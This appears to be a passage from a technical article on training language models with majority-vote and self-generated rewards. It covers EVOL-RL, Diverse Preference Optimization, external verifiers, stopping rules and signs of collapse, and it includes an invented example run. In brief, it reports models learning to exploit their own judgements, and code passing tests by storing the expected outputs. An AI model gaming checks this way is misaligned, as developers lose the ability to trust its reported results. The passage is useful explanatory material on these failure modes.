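| MATH training set | AIME 2024 | 10.0%, 32.4% | 12.1%, 23.2% | 20.7%, 47.6% |
| AIME 2024 | AIME 2024 | 10.0%, 32.4% | 16.7%, 16.7% | 20.6%, 40.9% |
| AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | 5.5%, 30.0% | 4.6%, 18.5% | 17.1%, 42.0% |

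The model trained by majority vote on AIME 2024 had the same pass@1 and pass@16 on those questions. It must have answered the same 5 of the 30 correctly every time and never solved the others, so sampling more answers didn't help. EVOL-RL raised both measures in all four rows. The gain in the last row is large even with the slightly lower figures in the paper's abstract, 16.4% and 37.9%.

This comparison changes three parts of the training at once, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the novelty reward. Zhou and colleagues argue that the entropy bonus and looser update limit are not enough by themselves.

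In EVOL-RL, the majority vote still decides whether an answer's reward is positive or negative. A wrong majority answer earns at least 0.5, while a correct answer that loses the vote earns at most −0.5. The update favours rollouts whose reward is above the group's average. If novelty averages 0.5 among both winning and losing rollouts and every answer is readable, even the most novel losing rollout is below average when the majority answer has more than a sixth of the rollouts. EVOL-RL can therefore encourage exploration when answers are widely scattered, but it still makes a correct answer less likely when that answer loses to a clear wrong majority.

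The method also rewards different reasoning, which may still lead to the same answer. For questions with several valid answers, a design such as MS-TTRL, which checks answers before favouring rare ones, is a better fit.

### Choosing good responses that are rare

Tasks such as creative writing have no single correct answer, but a developer may have a reward model that scores the quality of responses. The usual way to train on these scores is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the generative model more likely to produce one response, typically the highest-scoring, and less likely to produce another, typically the lowest-scoring. This can concentrate probability on a few responses even when many others are equally good.

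*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes how preference pairs are selected. From a set of sampled responses, the method picks the rarest one with a score near the top and the most common one with a score near the bottom. It can measure rarity by the model's own probabilities, by word frequencies or by asking another model.

In one test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to invent a person's first name, birthplace and occupation. Before training, it chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. Lanchantin and colleagues measured variety by dividing the number of different names, cities or occupations by the number of valid responses. Their method increased variety by up to 45.6% compared with ordinary DPO, without lowering quality. It also increased variety by 74.6% on a story-writing task.

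The result depends on the quality score. If the reward model gives a bad, unusual response a high score, the program is more likely to choose it because it is rare.

### Evidence from outside the model

A computer can often check an answer far more easily than a model can find it. He and colleagues give the example of indefinite integrals, where a program can test a proposed solution by calculating numerical values at several points. They argue that such checks are more promising than votes for long training runs, because a check does not become less reliable as the model changes.

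One experiment used Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Qwen3 models wrote expressions, then judged whether they were correct. The share of accurate rewards fell at around step 200 as the model learned to exploit its own judgements, but recovered and stayed above 50%. Performance kept improving, and the method did much better than rewarding confidence. This supports the idea that easy checks make better rewards, although the model still did the checking, and a short program could have calculated each expression exactly.

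The judge also had to follow its instructions well. One of two checking prompts failed with the 1.7-billion-parameter base model, but a version of the model trained to follow instructions worked with both prompts and improved from just over 60% accuracy to more than 80%.

Running a program gives stronger evidence, but tests cover only the inputs that someone has chosen. A function that should sort any list can pass three tests by storing the three expected results. As a model improves, it may find more of these gaps, which can make a test suite less reliable. If the same model writes both the program and the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding.

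A proof checker such as Lean leaves much less room for error, because it verifies that every step follows from the previous ones. But it checks the proof only against the formal statement it is given. Suppose a faulty translation of a problem into Lean assumes that x is both positive and less than −1. No such number exists, so any conclusion about x can be proved. For the reward to be trustworthy, someone therefore has to check the translation too. Proof checking also helps little with tasks such as summarising an article, where most of the requirements have no formal definition.

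A small set of gold labels works for any task that people can judge. Methods that mostly avoid labels can also need one, to choose an expert model for peer prediction or to tune TTRL-Guard. The main limit is precision. If a model is right about 60% of the time, the usual 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 questions, 5 points with 400 and 2 points with 2,500. Using the same questions at each check makes it easier to detect a change, but a developer who compares many versions of a model on one set may pick one that did well on it by chance. Keeping a second set for a single final test avoids this.

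Some of the labels should go to questions with unanimous votes, because the vote gives no warning of errors there. If a developer checks 60 randomly chosen unanimous answers and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 5%, because at a 5% error rate a sample that size would contain no errors only 4.6% of the time. The estimate applies only to the version of the model that gave those answers and to questions like those in the sample.

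### Limiting the amount of training

Stopping training early is the simplest way to keep the initial gains. But the agreement reward does not show when accuracy peaks, so a developer needs labelled questions to find the peak. The developer must also save earlier versions of the model, because the decline becomes clear only after it has begun.

In 2023, before most of this work on training with votes, Jacek Karwowski, Oliver Hayman and colleagues proposed a more formal stopping rule in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They represented a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. Expected reward is a linear function of these frequencies, so the proxy and the true goal each have a direction of fastest increase. Optimisation follows the proxy's direction until it reaches a limit, such as a frequency of zero, and then has to turn.

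Suppose the angle between the proxy's direction and the true goal's direction is at most θ. Any step within 90° − θ of the proxy's direction must also improve the true goal. The rule therefore stops training once the path has turned further than that, which is 60° if θ is 30°. The rule is cautious because the true angle may be smaller than θ, in which case further training could still have helped.

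Applying this rule to a question with three possible answers shows why a wrong majority is hard to deal with. Suppose the agreement reward favours A and the gold reward favours B. Probabilities must add up to 1, so only differences between the rewards matter. After subtracting the average from each, the rewards for A, B and C are (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) from the vote and (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3) from the gold label. The angle between these directions is 120°, so the rule would stop training before the first step. Over many such questions, with 80% of the votes correct, the angle would be about 46° and some training would be safe on average. But the model would still get worse on the other 20% unless learning from one question improved its answers to another. The rule also assumes that the proxy stays the same, but majority answers can change during training.

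A KL penalty limits how far the model moves, but the penalties in these experiments were much too weak to keep a winning answer's probability from rising sharply. Keeping an answer that starts at 40% from rising above 60% would require a β of about 1.2, according to the exponential formula given earlier, with the penalty measured from the original model. That is around 250 times the 0.005 that He and colleagues tried, and it would also prevent a correct answer from rising above 60%. Even the 0.005 penalty made training less stable.

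The number of updates per vote made a much larger difference. He and colleagues normally collected votes on 64 questions and then made a single update. When they split the batch into 64 separate updates, the model collapsed within 20 steps, because the later updates used votes from an outdated version of the model. Training also collapsed within 180 steps with 32 rollouts per vote and within 220 with 16, but remained stable for a full pass through the data with eight or fewer.

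Small training sets can prevent collapse, at least for the length of these experiments. In the earlier comparison of set sizes, 128 problems were still few enough to avoid it. When He and colleagues repeated the smaller runs with three random samples, they saw the same contrast between 32 and 512 problems each time. After 600 steps, the model trained on 32 problems had a KL divergence of 0.057 from the original, about half that of the model trained on 512. Training on the 40 questions of AMC 2023 was also stable, and it improved accuracy on AIME 2024 as well.

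A model can avoid collapse and still lose variety. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, but Zhou and colleagues found that training on voted answers to them lowered pass@16 on AIME 2025 from 30.0% to 18.5%. As described earlier, training on a small set can also fail completely if the model gets almost every question wrong at the start.

He and colleagues use the time to collapse to choose a model for later training with gold labels. It predicted the gains from that training better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 did. It should also work better on multiple-choice questions, where guessing inflates pass@k. With four options, 16 random guesses include the correct one 99% of the time.

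The seven tested models collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. Because none collapsed between steps 22 and 112, the test may separate strong candidates from weak ones without ranking similar models accurately. Model size could also distort the result, since larger models collapsed sooner in some of the other experiments. A late collapse is best treated as a reason to try a model, since it doesn't show how many steps of training on votes are safe.

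### Reading the signs during training

Suppose a developer trains a model on votes and regularly tests it on 400 separate questions with known answers, taking 16 samples for each. The developer tracks gold accuracy, pass@16 and three other measures:

- Agreement is the average share of samples that give a question's most common answer.
- Answer entropy is the entropy of the final answers to each question, averaged over the questions.
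- Answer overlap is the chance that two randomly chosen questions have the same majority answer.

The table follows an invented run from useful learning to complete collapse:

| Step | Agreement | Gold accuracy | Pass@16 | Answer entropy | Answer overlap | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 40% | 78% | 1.6 | 2% | Starting point |
| 100 | 65% | 54% | 79% | 1.0 | 2% | Useful learning |
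| 250 | 88% | 58% | 66% | 0.4 | 2% | Diversity collapse |
| 400 | 96% | 50% | 54% | 0.2 | 3% | Growing self-consistent errors |
| 550 | 97% | 31% | 36% | 0.1 | 30% | One answer spreading across questions |
| 700 | 100% | 2% | 2% | 0 | 99% | Constant-answer collapse |

At step 100, rising agreement is a good sign because accuracy has risen too and the model can still solve as many questions as before. By step 250, a single answer is slightly more likely to be correct, but pass@16 has dropped by 13 points. The model no longer finds correct answers to about 50 questions it could sometimes solve at step 100.

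At step 400, agreement is almost complete, yet 46% of the questions have no correct sample. Most of these errors now look just like reliable answers. Agreement, entropy and overlap could have the same values in a model that was right 95% of the time, so only the two measures that use gold labels can reveal the problem.

Answer overlap between questions becomes useful later. An increase from 3% to 30% could mean that the same answer is now the model's most common answer to more than half the questions, even though their correct answers differ. On yes-or-no questions, overlap is high from the start, so the developer should compare it with the overlap among the correct answers. The developer should measure entropy over final answers rather than tokens, because random text can hide a collapse in the answers.

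If the questions have several valid answers, the developer also needs the recovery rate, because a model that gives only one valid answer to each question can still have perfect accuracy and pass@16.

The best version to keep from this run depends on how it will be used. For a service that gives each user one answer, the model from step 250 has the highest accuracy, although its lead over step 100 is within the margin of error. For further training, or for any system that samples several answers and checks them, the model from step 100 is the better choice.
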